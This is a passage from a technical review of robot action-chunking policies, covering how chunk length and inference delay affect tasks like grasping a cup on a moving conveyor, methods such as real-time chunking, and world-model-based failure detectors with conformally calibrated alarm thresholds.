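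Another way to prevent switching is to make each new chunk resemble the last. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) does this by sampling several chunks and favouring those closest to the previous decision. Zeng and colleagues object that tying new actions to old ones also slows the response to a real change.

### How much of the benefit comes from reduced compounding?

Zeng and colleagues consider compounding errors a secondary reason for long horizons, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped even when the demonstrator was a program without memory. The amount of training data may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 demonstrations, and Zeng and colleagues also found that 4 actions worked better than 1 with 100 demonstrations from their own memoryless program. The advantage disappeared with 200 or more demonstrations.

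In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested the common explanation that chunks help because the policy makes fewer decisions. They built a delayed policy that uses an image from several steps earlier but still computes a new action at every step, so it makes as many decisions as a policy without chunks. On 90 LIBERO tasks with 50 demonstrations each, it matched or exceeded the chunked policy's average success, so fewer decisions can't be the main benefit of chunking on these tasks.

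An image from ten steps earlier even predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current image did. Human reaction delays could produce this pattern, since people act on what they saw a moment ago. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the benefit to less compounding of errors and to an averaging effect. A chunked policy learns to predict an action from images of many ages, so it behaves somewhat like a group of models with different errors.

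Old images did little harm on LIBERO, where Sawada and Kasahara's policy often succeeded even without sensors. On the belt, an image that is ten 20-millisecond steps old shows the cup 4 centimetres behind where it is now.

### Why no fixed length suits a whole task

Picking up the cup involves several movements with different tolerances. While the arm crosses empty space, its servos damp errors and being a centimetre off does no harm, so 64 actions may be fine. When the fingers close around the cup, an error of more than a centimetre ruins the grasp, and contact can amplify errors. With w = 1 millimetre and g = 1.05, the error stays under a centimetre for eight actions. Once the grip is firm, the cup moves with the hand and a long chunk is acceptable again. A fixed horizon of eight actions would waste calls during the approach and the lift, and one of 64 would risk the grasp.

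Several methods that choose the horizon during the task produce this pattern. In *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026), the estimated horizon lengthens as the arm reaches for a cube and shortens as it grasps or places it. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) adds a small module that learns the horizon from the current observation and the proposed chunk. Policies with this module succeeded more often than those with fixed horizons tuned for the same assembly and insertion tasks, which is evidence that the best horizon varies within a task as well as between tasks.

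Pan and colleagues added a monitor that interrupts a chunk when the camera images stop changing as expected. It made 83.7 percent of its interruptions during phases the researchers had marked as critical, such as grasping and alignment, although those phases may also have taken up much of each attempt.

Nie and colleagues' method needs no additional training. An arm usually slows down before it makes contact or lets go, so the program finds the first marked slowdown in the predicted chunk and replans there. While placing a shoe, the robot carried out between 14 and 37 actions at a time. Average success on RoboTwin rose from 57.8 percent with the best of three fixed horizons to 64.2 percent. But the program sets the horizon from the predicted movement alone, so if the belt doubled its speed during the approach, the arm would still continue to the planned slowdown before taking a new image.

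## What happens while the model is still computing?

Even when a robot replans often, it acts on old images because each new chunk of actions takes time to compute. Cai, Liu and Rong (2026), in *World Action Models in Real Time*, measured this inference delay on a two-armed robot. Their team develops Motubrain, a world action model. The robot carries out ten actions a second, and its model predicts them in chunks of 24. Taking a photograph, sending it to the computer, running the model and returning the commands takes a median of 0.8 seconds, enough time for the robot to carry out eight actions.

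Suppose the photograph shows a cup on a belt that moves at 20 centimetres per second. While the model computes, the cup keeps moving and the robot carries out the previous chunk of actions. By the time the new chunk is ready, the time for its first eight actions has passed, so the robot never uses them.

| Action in the new chunk | Age of the photograph | Distance the cup has moved |
|---|---|---|
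| 1 to 8 | 0 to 0.7 s | Skipped, because their time has passed |
| 9 | 0.8 s | 16 cm |
| 16 | 1.5 s | 30 cm |
| 24 | 2.3 s | 46 cm |

Sending commands more often doesn't make the images they are based on any newer. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has a delay of 100 milliseconds and receives 50 commands a second, carrying out an action every 20 milliseconds. Its first action is based on an image 100 milliseconds old, the next on one 120 milliseconds old, and so on.

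### The Smith predictor

Control engineers met this problem long before neural networks. If a controller receives measurements late, it keeps correcting an error that its earlier commands have already removed, and the machine overshoots. In 1957 Otto Smith proposed running a model of the machine without the delay alongside the real one. The controller works with the model's present output, corrected by the model's most recent known error:

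estimate(t) = m(t) + [y(t − D) − m(t − D)].

Here D is the delay, m is the model's output, and y(t − D) is the measurement that has just arrived. For example, a robot hand follows the cup at 20 centimetres per second, and the camera image arrives 0.8 seconds late. The model's estimate of the hand's position was 9 centimetres when the camera took the image and is 25 now. The image shows that the hand was at 10. The residual is 1 centimetre, and adding it to 25 gives an estimated present position of 26.

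The Smith predictor needs an accurate model and the right value of D. It works well for the hand because the hand's movement follows from commands the robot has already issued. The cup's movement doesn't depend on those commands. If the belt doubles its speed just after the camera takes the image, a prediction across the delay puts the cup 16 centimetres behind its real position.

VLASH, a method for VLAs, applies part of this idea. According to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it uses the commands under way to calculate where the robot's joints will be when the new chunk is ready. It gives the model these positions and the current camera image, which will be outdated by then. In the belt example, the model would receive the hand's position 0.8 seconds from now but the cup's current position, 16 centimetres short of where the cup will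 be. Another method, A2C2, adds a small network that adjusts each action in the chunk using the latest observation.

### Waiting or overlapping

The simplest way to handle the delay is synchronous execution, in which the arm stops after each chunk and waits for the next. This only slows the robot down when it folds a towel, since the towel stays where it is, but a cup on a belt moves during every wait. Asynchronous execution avoids the pauses by computing the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one.

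*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han et al., 2026) compared synchronous and asynchronous methods using π0.5 and a Franka arm that picked a cube off a conveyor. When the robot carried out ten actions per chunk, the synchronous policies succeeded in 20 percent of trials and the asynchronous methods in 60 to 75 percent. The belt was stationary or ran at 2.5 or 5 centimetres per second, at most a quarter of the speed in the cup example.

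A shorter delay alone did not give the best results. FASTER, which delivers the first actions of a chunk early, did no better than a slower method that joined successive chunks smoothly. The best method, ABPolicy, describes the movement as a smooth curve and fits each new curve to the last one. When Li and colleagues sped up the arm from 20 to 30 actions a second on the faster belt, ABPolicy's successes rose from 2 to 14 out of 15 trials, because the cube moved less during each chunk.

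Chunks need joining because successive samples can follow different plans, and the delay makes a switch between them more abrupt. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) illustrates this with an arm that has to get past an obstacle. The current chunk takes the arm over it. The next chunk goes under, which would also work, but it arrives seven actions later, when the arm is already rising. Switching at that point makes the arm jerk downwards. Averaging the two plans reduces the jerk but sends the arm towards the obstacle.

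### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine's solution, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the movement that is already under way. It borrows from image inpainting, in which a generative model fills a hole in a picture so that it fits the surroundings. Here the surroundings are the actions that the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and the model fills in what comes after them. The method works with existing diffusion policies and similar models without retraining:

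1. The arm carries out the current chunk. After a minimum number of actions, the program takes the latest image and starts computing a new chunk in the background.
2. The program assumes that the computation will take as long as the slowest recent one, say d actions. The next d actions of the current chunk are now committed.
3. The model starts the new chunk from random numbers. At each noise-removal pass, the program estimates the finished chunk and compares it with the current one wherever they overlap.
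4. The program pushes the new chunk towards the current one, strongly for the committed actions and more weakly for later ones.
5. When the new chunk is ready, the arm switches to the first action whose time has not yet passed.

For a chunk of H actions, when the robot has carried out s actions between the starts of two computations, the strength of the push on action i is

W(i) = 1 for i < d,

W(i) = c(e^c − 1)/(e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1),

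W(i) = 0 for the last s actions,

counting from i = 0. With H = 16, s = 5 and d = 4, the first four actions get full weight. The weight then drops to 0.71 for the fifth action, 0.19 for the eighth and 0.01 for the eleventh. The last five actions lie beyond the end of the current chunk, so there is nothing to match. If the program pushed only on the committed actions, a short delay would give it little to work with, and the new chunk could still switch to the other side of the obstacle.

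The real-robot tests used π0.5 on a two-armed system and covered six tasks, including striking a match to light a candle, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The 480 attempts took 28 hours of robot time. Black and colleagues measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. Real-time chunking lost no throughput when they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of artificial delay, while synchronous execution lost more with each increase. Averaging overlapping chunks failed completely at both delays, because the arms oscillated until a protective stop switched them off.

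Real-time chunking also made fewer mistakes. It completed tasks sooner than synchronous execution even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses, probably because stopping and starting creates situations that were not in the demonstrations. But blankets, shirts and dishes mostly stay still until the robot moves them, so good results at a delay of 0.3 seconds don't show that the robot could pick a cup off a conveyor belt, where the cup would move 6 centimetres in that time. The method also did best in 12 fast simulated tasks, such as throwing and catching, though with small networks trained for each task.

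### Learning to continue a movement

The push in real-time chunking requires extra calculations at every noise-removal pass. These lengthened the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, which adds to the delay that the method is meant to hide. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved this work into training. For each recorded chunk, the program picks a random delay d and gives the network the first d actions as the demonstrator performed them. It adds noise to the remaining actions, and the network learns to recover them. The program ignores errors in the first d actions, because the robot will already have carried them out. The network therefore learns

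p( a(d … H−1) | image, a(0 … d−1) ),

the distribution of the later actions given the image and the committed actions. During operation, the robot supplies the committed actions from its current chunk.

On the same simulated tasks, the trained version did better than the original at delays of two or more actions and very slightly worse at shorter ones. In real tests with π0.6, a successor to π0.5, the two versions performed about equally at building cardboard boxes and making espresso, but the trained version had a total delay of 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original. The trained version can use only the committed actions, whereas the original also uses the rest of the old chunk. Developers also have to decide before training which delays the robot might encounter.

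Giving the network the committed actions can make it rely less on the camera. Successive actions in a demonstration are usually similar, so the network can often predict the next one by continuing the last few. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which presents a VLA from the electronics company Xiaomi, reports that this shortcut makes the policy less reactive. Xiaomi's engineers changed the network so that it uses the committed actions directly only when predicting the first new ones. For later actions, it has to rely on the image and the instruction.

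Even when chunks join smoothly, another mismatch remains. A policy normally learns to predict a whole chunk on the assumption that the robot will carry it out from the beginning, but with a delay, the robot begins with old actions chosen from an older image. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train the policy to handle this mismatch. Like the trained version of real-time chunking, the method ignores errors in an opening stretch of each chunk, which varies randomly in length. It also gradually replaces the demonstrator's actions in the training input with the policy's own, less accurate ones. Robots using policies trained this way completed more tasks in simulation and in three real settings, and the method can be combined with real-time chunking.

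### Six strategies on one robot

Cai and colleagues compared six strategies on their own robot. In the first, the robot waited for each chunk. In the second, it kept moving while the model computed the next chunk, but the system didn't try to join the chunks. Two others averaged the old and new actions, one after the model had finished the new chunk and the other during each noise-removal pass. The last two were the original and trained versions of real-time chunking.

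In the conveyor task, the robot moved five objects from a belt to a bin and earned 10 points for picking up each one and 10 for placing it. In the second task, it inserted a block into a slot. In the third, it put a bowl of food into a microwave. The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the strategies.

| Strategy | Conveyor | Block into slot | Food into microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
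| Waiting | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
| Overlap without joining | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Averaging afterwards | 40 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Averaging during generation | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Trained real-time chunking | 96 | 70 | 96 |

The sixth strategy, the original real-time chunking, scored 30 on the conveyor.

Waiting and simple overlap scored the same on the conveyor task. The waiting robot stood still while the objects moved past, and the overlapping one kept moving but jerked too much at each switch to pick them up. Averaging during generation removed most of the jerks and did well on the conveyor task, but it scored worst on the slot task. The average of two slightly different plans for inserting a block may not lead into the slot. Waiting did best on that task because the slot doesn't move and the robot follows each plan exactly.

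Each score comes from only five trials. On the slot task, waiting scored an average of 2.5 points higher than trained real-time chunking. That is 12.5 points over all five trials, the penalty for a single failed first grasp. The trained version was faster, taking 12 seconds instead of 19. The conveyor result is more convincing because the five trials involved 25 objects and the gap between 20 and 96 points is large.

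The original version scored 30 here, whereas it was the best method at every delay in Black and colleagues' results. Cai and colleagues found that its push was too weak on their model. When they replayed recorded data, successive chunks still differed clearly in the actions that should have been identical. The extra calculations also lengthened the delay. Their delay of 0.8 seconds was already more than twice the longest that Black and colleagues had tested on real robots. The settings may also have contributed, because the original method requires s to be at least d, and Cai and colleagues list s as 4 and d as 8. The comparison therefore shows that the original method can fail on a slow model with a moving target, but it does not show that the trained version is always better.

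The delay also varies between computations, mainly because of the network and the graphics processor. If the program allows for a delay of eight actions and the computation takes ten, the arm starts the new chunk at a point it should have passed two actions earlier, and it jumps. Overestimating the delay does little harm, but Cai and colleagues used the median, which up to half of all computations can exceed. The original real-time chunking uses the longest recent delay instead.

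### Predicting the scene during the movement

A world action model can also predict what the scene will look like when the current chunk ends. LingBot-VA 2.0, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, does this while the arm moves. Suppose the current chunk closes the fingers around the cup. The model uses its history of real images and the current chunk to predict the latent state after the grasp. It then computes the next chunk, which lifts the cup, from that predicted state. The lift is ready when the grasp ends, so the arm doesn't have to pause.

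When the real image of the grasp arrives, the program uses it to overwrite the predicted state, so the next prediction starts from what actually happened. The first LingBot-VA similarly replaced generated frames with real ones.

This correction comes one chunk late. If the fingers miss the cup, the model has already computed the lift as if they would hold it. The arm lifts an empty gripper, and only the chunk after that can respond to the miss. At 50 actions a second, a chunk of 32 actions would last 0.64 seconds, so the robot would take almost 1.3 seconds to respond to a change that came just after the start of a chunk.

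Zhang and colleagues advertise a speed of 225 hertz for LingBot-VA 2.0, which they get by dividing the 32 actions in a chunk by the 142 milliseconds it takes to compute them. The model can take in new images only about seven times a second. Version 2.0 succeeded in 93.6 percent of attempts on RoboTwin, compared with 92.2 percent for the first version, but the two also differ in training and architecture, and no experiment isolates the effect of predicting ahead. Zhang and colleagues also show the robot working at a conveyor belt and playing air hockey, but they don't give success rates.

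### A slow scene model and a fast action model

*AHA-WAM* (2026) describes a model that divides the work between two networks running at different speeds. The large network, with 5 billion parameters, models how the scene will develop over 64 steps and updates its output only occasionally. The small network, with 1 billion parameters, computes actions in chunks of 16, guided by the large network's internal features. Because these features soon become outdated, a third component adjusts them to the latest camera image before each new chunk, without running the large network again.

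The small network must also work with the guide at any point between two updates. During training, the program shifts the start of the action chunks by a random number of steps so that the network is trained on guides of different ages.

Fast-WAM, the model on which the design builds, had a success rate of 91.8 percent on RoboTwin. Splitting the networks without these measures lowered the rate to 88.6 percent. Adding a memory of past images raised it to 91.0 percent, and adjusting the features to the latest image without the memory raised it to 91.5 percent. The full system reached 92.8 percent. On four real-world tasks, the full system succeeded in 78 percent of attempts, compared with 68 percent for Fast-WAM and 77 percent for π0.5.

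A new chunk takes 41 milliseconds to compute, so the robot can respond to about 24 new images a second. The cup on the belt moves less than a centimetre during the computation. If *AHA-WAM* counted actions the way Zhang and colleagues do, its speed would be about 387 hertz. A faster variant takes 18 milliseconds and has a 90.2 percent success rate. Like Fast-WAM, neither version generates future frames when it runs.

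In *πR²*, Park and Tulsiani (2026) give the policy the robot's joint readings at every step, while the slower image features arrive whenever they are ready. With this design and other changes, a large existing policy could replan 25 times a second. After a missed grasp, such a policy could in principle react to the gap between the fingers before the next image features arrive.

If the model is fast enough, the robot may hardly need to commit any actions. In *RealtimeWAM*, Lv, Du and colleagues (2026) cut Fast-WAM's computing time on a large data-centre processor from more than 300 milliseconds to 12. They trained the action network to do in one noise-removal pass what had taken many. They also let it start before the video network had finished, which is possible because each of its layers needs the output of only one video-network layer. The average success rate in simulation fell by less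 than one percentage point. Twelve milliseconds is less than the 20 milliseconds between actions at 50 actions a second. But this counts only the model's computing time, and a robot that sends its images to a data centre also has to wait for the camera and the network connection.

### When the committed movement is wrong

All these ways of joining chunks depend on the current movement still being roughly right. If a person reaches into the arm's path, the new chunk should change the movement as sharply as the arm safely can. Cai and colleagues point out that the committed actions are then harmful, and that none of their six strategies can handle such a sudden change. With their delay, a robot's hand moving at 50 centimetres per second would travel 40 centimetres before the first action that takes the person into account, and would then need more distance to stop.

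An outdated plan can still cause harm after the robot has finished the committed actions. The original real-time chunking also pulls later actions towards the old plan, and a network that has learned to copy recent actions may keep the robot moving in the same direction. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) raises the same concern about models trained to continue a committed movement, and reports that existing methods succeed much less often on LIBERO when the delay is long.

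*React When You Need To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) responds sooner by starting a new computation early if the scene changes. Fifteen times a second, a small network compares the latest image with the one used for the current chunk and estimates how far a person's actions would now differ from the plan. Two high estimates in a row trigger a new computation. In one test, a Franka arm carried a cube to a plate while a person repeatedly put a hand in its way. In another, a person kept moving the plate. Averaged over these tests and one with a stationary obstacle, the robot succeeded in 95 percent of attempts, 55 percentage points more than the best of the alternatives, which included real-time chunking.

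The trigger takes about 0.07 to 0.13 seconds to respond, and the model takes another 0.17 seconds to produce a new chunk. The program then blends the two chunks, starting with only the old one. If about a second of the old chunk remains, it still makes up half of the command a third of a second after the switch. Wu and colleagues' robot still avoided the hand in most trials. But the arm keeps following the old chunk while the model computes, so stopping it sooner would require a separate component that can cancel committed actions.

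## How can a robot tell that a prediction has failed?

A robot can detect a failed prediction by comparing each whole camera image with the predicted one and raising an alarm when they differ too much, but this method is too sensitive to harmless changes in lighting. A shadow across a conveyor belt can change the image more than a cup slipping out of the robot's fingers, so any threshold low enough to catch the slip would also make the robot stop for the shadow.

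What an image means also depends on what the robot has just done. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, give the example of an object resting on a table. This is normal before a grasp, a sign of a missed grasp after a command to lift, and correct again once the robot has put the object down. A useful check therefore has to account for the robot's actions as well as its images.

### Can the remaining actions still succeed?

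Wang and colleagues built a runtime verifier for Motus called FFDC (future forward dynamics causal attention). Hansen and Wang's warning signals come from inside the model, but FFDC uses a new camera image. It estimates whether the next actions in the chunk can still succeed, not whether the prediction was accurate. For example, a grasp with a centimetre of clearance can still succeed if the cup is 3 millimetres from its predicted position.

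The verifier is a small network with four inputs:

- the instruction, as features that Motus has computed from it
- the latent frames that Motus predicted for the moments just before and after the present
- the next planned actions
- the latest real camera image.

Motus produces the first three in the same call that produces the action chunk, and the program stores them. For each check, the program only has to encode the new image and combine it with the stored values. The network relates each predicted future frame only to actions up to that frame's time, which helps it connect an action with its expected effect. It outputs a score e between 0 and 1. The robot continues if e is at least 0.5 and otherwise replans.

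Suppose the belt doubles its speed just after the first photograph. After 0.3 seconds, the stored frame shows the cup at 6 centimetres and the new image shows it at 12. The remaining actions would close the fingers behind the cup, so a good verifier should give a low score while there is still time to compute a new chunk.

Wang and colleagues trained the verifier on segments labelled as working or failing. The working segments came from demonstrations and a few successful runs. The failing segments came from a few failed runs and from demonstrations that the researchers altered by swapping actions within a segment, reversing the gripper's commands, adding noise to the second half, or shrinking the last movements. They labelled every altered segment as failing. But when Xu and colleagues ran altered movements in simulation, most still succeeded. Some of the verifier's training labels may therefore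 be wrong, which could teach it to reject plans that would have worked.

### What the verifier added

The table shows results on all 50 RoboTwin tasks with randomised scenes, from 100 attempts at each task.

| Method | Success | Model calls per attempt | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Motus, 16 actions | 85.7% | 5.5 | 24.5 s |
| 64 actions, no check | 87.4% | 1.7 | 13.7 s |
| Check of image similarity | 85.1% | 2.0 | 31.0 s |
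| Check of latent similarity | 85.4% | 1.8 | 16.6 s |
| Comparison with a fresh plan | 84.4% | 2.0, plus one per check | 19.4 s |
| FFDC | 88.2% | 1.7 | 16.2 s |

Both similarity checks did worse than carrying out all 64 actions with no check. Comparing the old plan with a fresh one did worst, and each comparison took 1.9 seconds because it required another run of the large model. An FFDC check takes 15 milliseconds, during which the cup on the belt moves 3 millimetres. FFDC had the highest success rate, but its lead over unchecked 64-action chunks was 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over the original Motus came from the longer chunks and the training for them.

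The verifier made a bigger difference on the real Unitree robot. Success rose to 75.0 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for 16-action chunks and 61.7 percent for unchecked 64-action chunks. The robot needed 6.6 model calls per attempt, 74 percent fewer than the 25.4 with short chunks, and finished in 41 seconds instead of 84. Unchecked long chunks needed 6.4 calls, so the gain over them came almost entirely from replanning at better moments rather than more often. Assuming 20 attempts per task, FFDC succeeded 11 more times than the short chunks, which could be due to chance, and 16 more times than the unchecked long ones, which is less likely to be.

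Wang and colleagues also removed the verifier's inputs one at a time and measured success on the five hard simulated tasks.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full verifier | 76.4% |
| Without the instruction | 74.8% |
| Without the planned actions | 73.4% |
| Without the real image | 72.4% |
| Without the predicted frames | 71.6% |
| No verifier, 64 actions | 74.0% |

Three of the four reduced versions did worse than using no verifier. Each rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the ranking of the inputs is uncertain, but an incomplete check evidently helps little or not at all. Without the real image, the verifier can't detect a slip and can only reject plans that look wrong in advance.

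In a separate analysis of about 2,000 simulated runs, the verifier's AUROC was 0.786, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failing run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Chance would be 0.5. Wang and colleagues also looked at runs with the same tasks and starting conditions but no verification. These failed in 77.8 percent of the cases the verifier had flagged for replanning and 31.6 percent of those it had passed, so more than a fifth of the flagged plans would have worked. Both failure rates are above the 26 percent of hard-task attempts that failed without a verifier, so the sample must have contained an unusually large share of failures. Both rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

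### Predicting the effect of each action

A VLA predicts no frames, so a checker for a VLA needs its own source of predictions. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate world model and then freezes it, so that further training of the policy can't change it. The model predicts the latent states of up to eight future steps from each new image and the remaining actions. The program compares the next image with the prediction and divides the difference, or residual, by its usual size in successful runs. Contact, occlusion and sensor noise cause brief residuals, so a second small network estimates the risk of failure from the last 32 steps.

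Liu and colleagues tested the system in simulated kitchens, where they bumped or moved objects and disturbed the robot's base and joints. They counted an alarm as timely if it came after the disturbance began and early enough for a new plan to take effect while at least one of the repairs they tested could still save the attempt. All the signals in the table had a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent per run.

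| Signal | Timely detections |
|---|---|
| CheckVLA | 77.9% |
| Network that reads the policy's internal features | 68.6% |
| Disagreement between sampled action chunks | 64.8% |
| World model that doesn't receive the actions | 48.6% |
| World model trained with shuffled actions | 37.9% |

Removing the actions from the world model lowered performance by 29 percentage points. Without them, the model can't distinguish a cup the gripper pushed from one that moved for another reason. Judging each residual without the 32-step history lowered timely detections to 66.1 percent.

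The average success rate on ordinary tasks was 31.5 percent when the alarm triggered replanning and 27.6 percent when the robot replanned at regular intervals with the same number of model calls. Adding better repairs and a memory of past images to the alarm raised the rate to 36.1 percent.

CheckVLA also tries to avoid false alarms from harmless changes, such as a shadow. Liu and colleagues included harmless changes in the risk network's training, then tested it with camera jitter, brief occlusion, altered backgrounds and small displacements that corrected themselves. It raised an alarm in 6.5 percent of these runs, compared with 14.8 percent for a version trained without harmless changes.

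Zhang and colleagues' Foresight system also uses an action-conditioned world model, but it doesn't calculate a residual. Before each action chunk, the model predicts the latent state that the chunk should produce. A second network uses the sequence of these predictions to estimate whether the run will fail. This network learns from complete runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when each failure began.

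On LIBERO-Long, where runs last about 250 steps, Foresight's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.91 for a detector that uses the policy's internal features. On household tasks averaging more than 8,500 steps, Foresight's AUROC was 0.76 and the other detector's was 0.72. Predicted latent states may therefore be more useful in longer tasks, although the difference is small. On real robots, Foresight's AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93.

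### When several futures are plausible

A large residual doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. A cup might turn slightly left or right as the fingers close on it. If the model happened to generate a left turn, a right turn would produce a residual even though both are normal.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) detects failures by running a generative model backwards. Normally, the model turns random numbers into a future latent state, given the recent images and the actions. The program instead starts from the latent state that the camera recorded and calculates which random numbers would have produced it. If these are of ordinary size, the model could easily have generated that outcome. If they are extremely large, the outcome was implausible, and the program raises an alarm. The failure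 score therefore doesn't depend on which future the model happened to sample.

The checker trained only on successful demonstrations. In tests of four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot, it used the wrist camera to detect 95.6 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5 percent of successful runs. The averages over four training runs were 93.4 and 4.7 percent. Alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, by which time the cup on the belt would have moved almost 20 centimetres.

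### Forces that cameras miss

In *FAWAM*, He, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that weak contact, excessive pressure and jamming are hard to recognise in an image. Their world action model predicts the robot's actions along with the forces and torques at its wrist. The model runs once a second, while a smaller network compares the predicted forces with those measured by a wrist sensor ten times a second. This network outputs an adjustment to the remaining actions and a score for whether it is needed. The robot applies the adjustment only if the score exceeds 0.8. The network learned from 20 episodes per task in which a person took over whenever the contact looked wrong.

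On four tasks, such as wiping a vase and peeling a cucumber, the full system succeeded in 85 percent of attempts, compared with 74 percent without the adjustments. The difference was much larger when He and colleagues disturbed the task, for example by tilting the whiteboard that the robot was wiping. The robot then succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with adjustments, compared with 3 without them. On the cucumber and vase tasks, adjustments computed without force readings hardly helped. The robot succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts with them, compared with 29 with no adjustments and 36 with the full system.

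Force predictions have their own errors. *CW-WAM* (2026), which describes a later model of this kind, reports a typical error of 2.8 newtons while contact forces are changing. A 200-gram cup weighs about 2 newtons, so a robot relying on wrist forces alone might not detect that it had dropped the cup, although it could detect a jam.

### When the checker shares the policy's errors

A checker can miss more failures if it shares an image encoder or training data with the policy. Suppose a policy fails in 10 percent of runs and a checker misses 20 percent of failures. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the failure, 2 percent of all runs fail without an alarm. Now suppose half of the failures occur because the image encoder represents a cup lying on its side as an upright one, and the checker uses the same encoder. The checker then can't distinguish the real cup from the predicted one,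 so it misses all of these failures. It still misses 20 percent of the others, so 6 percent of all runs fail without an alarm. Sharing training data can have the same effect, because a checker trained on very few missed grasps may classify an unclear image as a success.

FFDC relies on Motus for three of its four inputs, so it could inherit errors in this way. CheckVLA's separate encoder and world model reduce the risk. Liu and colleagues compared CheckVLA's alarms on undisturbed runs with those from the policy's most useful internal signal. The policy's signal flagged 23 percent of the runs, which contained 26 percent of the failures, hardly better than choosing runs at random. CheckVLA flagged 34 percent of the runs, which contained 65 percent of the failures. Nearly half of all failures occurred in runs where the policy's signal was low and CheckVLA's was high.

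Some of this advantage comes from timing, because the policy's signal was computed when the policy issued the chunk. In the test with deliberate disturbances, recomputing the policy's features after every image raised timely detections from 68.6 to 73.1 percent, about halfway to CheckVLA's 77.9 percent. Each update took about 0.34 seconds, too slow for a robot that acts ten times a second.

It is hard to make a failure detector completely independent of the policy it monitors. CheckVLA's risk network learned partly from failures of that policy. Foresight uses no internal features of the policy, but its accuracy still depends on which policy's runs it was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on runs of π0.5 and tested it on ACT, a smaller policy, its AUROC was 0.94. When they trained it on ACT and tested it on π0.5, its AUROC was 0.56, close to chance. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes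 recovers from a missed grasp, and that a detector trained on a policy that rarely recovers may mistake the recovery for a failure.

A checker can still be useful when it shares components with the policy. Huang and colleagues' checker uses the same frozen image encoder and demonstrations as the policy, and it still detected most failures in their tests. Using a different kind of sensor can also make a check more independent. FAWAM predicts forces and actions with the same network, but camera errors don't affect the force sensor.

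### Setting the alarm threshold

All these checkers produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it may rise before the robot reacts. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from past successful runs. For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 successful runs that the checker did not train on.
2. Note the highest risk score in each run.
3. Sort these 99 peaks and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

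If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the probability of a false alarm at any point in the run is at most 5 in 100. This works whatever the distribution of the scores. In general, with N runs and an error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where

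k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and α = 0.05, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest peak of all. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee 5 percent.

The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of runs the engineer might have collected. For a particular set of 99 runs, the true rate typically differs from 5 percent by about two percentage points.

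CheckVLA and Foresight let the threshold change during the task:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + q·σ(t).

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the usual score and its spread at time t in successful runs, and conformal calibration sets q. The robot can then tolerate a higher score while its fingers touch the cup than while its arm crosses empty space.

Some published error rates are based on too few runs to support them. Zhang and colleagues chose the error rate at which Foresight best balanced detecting failures and passing successful runs, which was 2 percent on LIBERO-Long and 20 percent on the longest household tasks. Their data split left about 25 successful runs for calibration on LIBERO-Long, but a 2 percent guarantee needs at least 49. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes another detector, omits the small-sample correction and so calls its error level approximate.

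### When conditions change

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new run is statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) note that it covers only successful runs under familiar conditions. It doesn't limit the number of missed failures, so a checker that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. In CheckVLA, the guarantee also covers only the first alarm, because a run that continues after a repair no longer resembles the uninterrupted runs used for calibration.

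A modest distribution shift can make the calibrated threshold unreliable. Suppose the peaks of successful runs follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so the 5 percent threshold is about 13.3. If a new lamp above the belt raises every peak by 2, the threshold is only 0.65 standard deviations above the new mean, and 26 percent of successful runs trigger an alarm. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour as other causes of distribution shift.

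This problem may have affected CheckVLA. Liu and colleagues' figures for undisturbed runs imply that about 24 percent of the successful ones exceeded a threshold that only 5 percent were meant to exceed. The monitor was not trained on the scenes in these runs, which may explain part of the gap.

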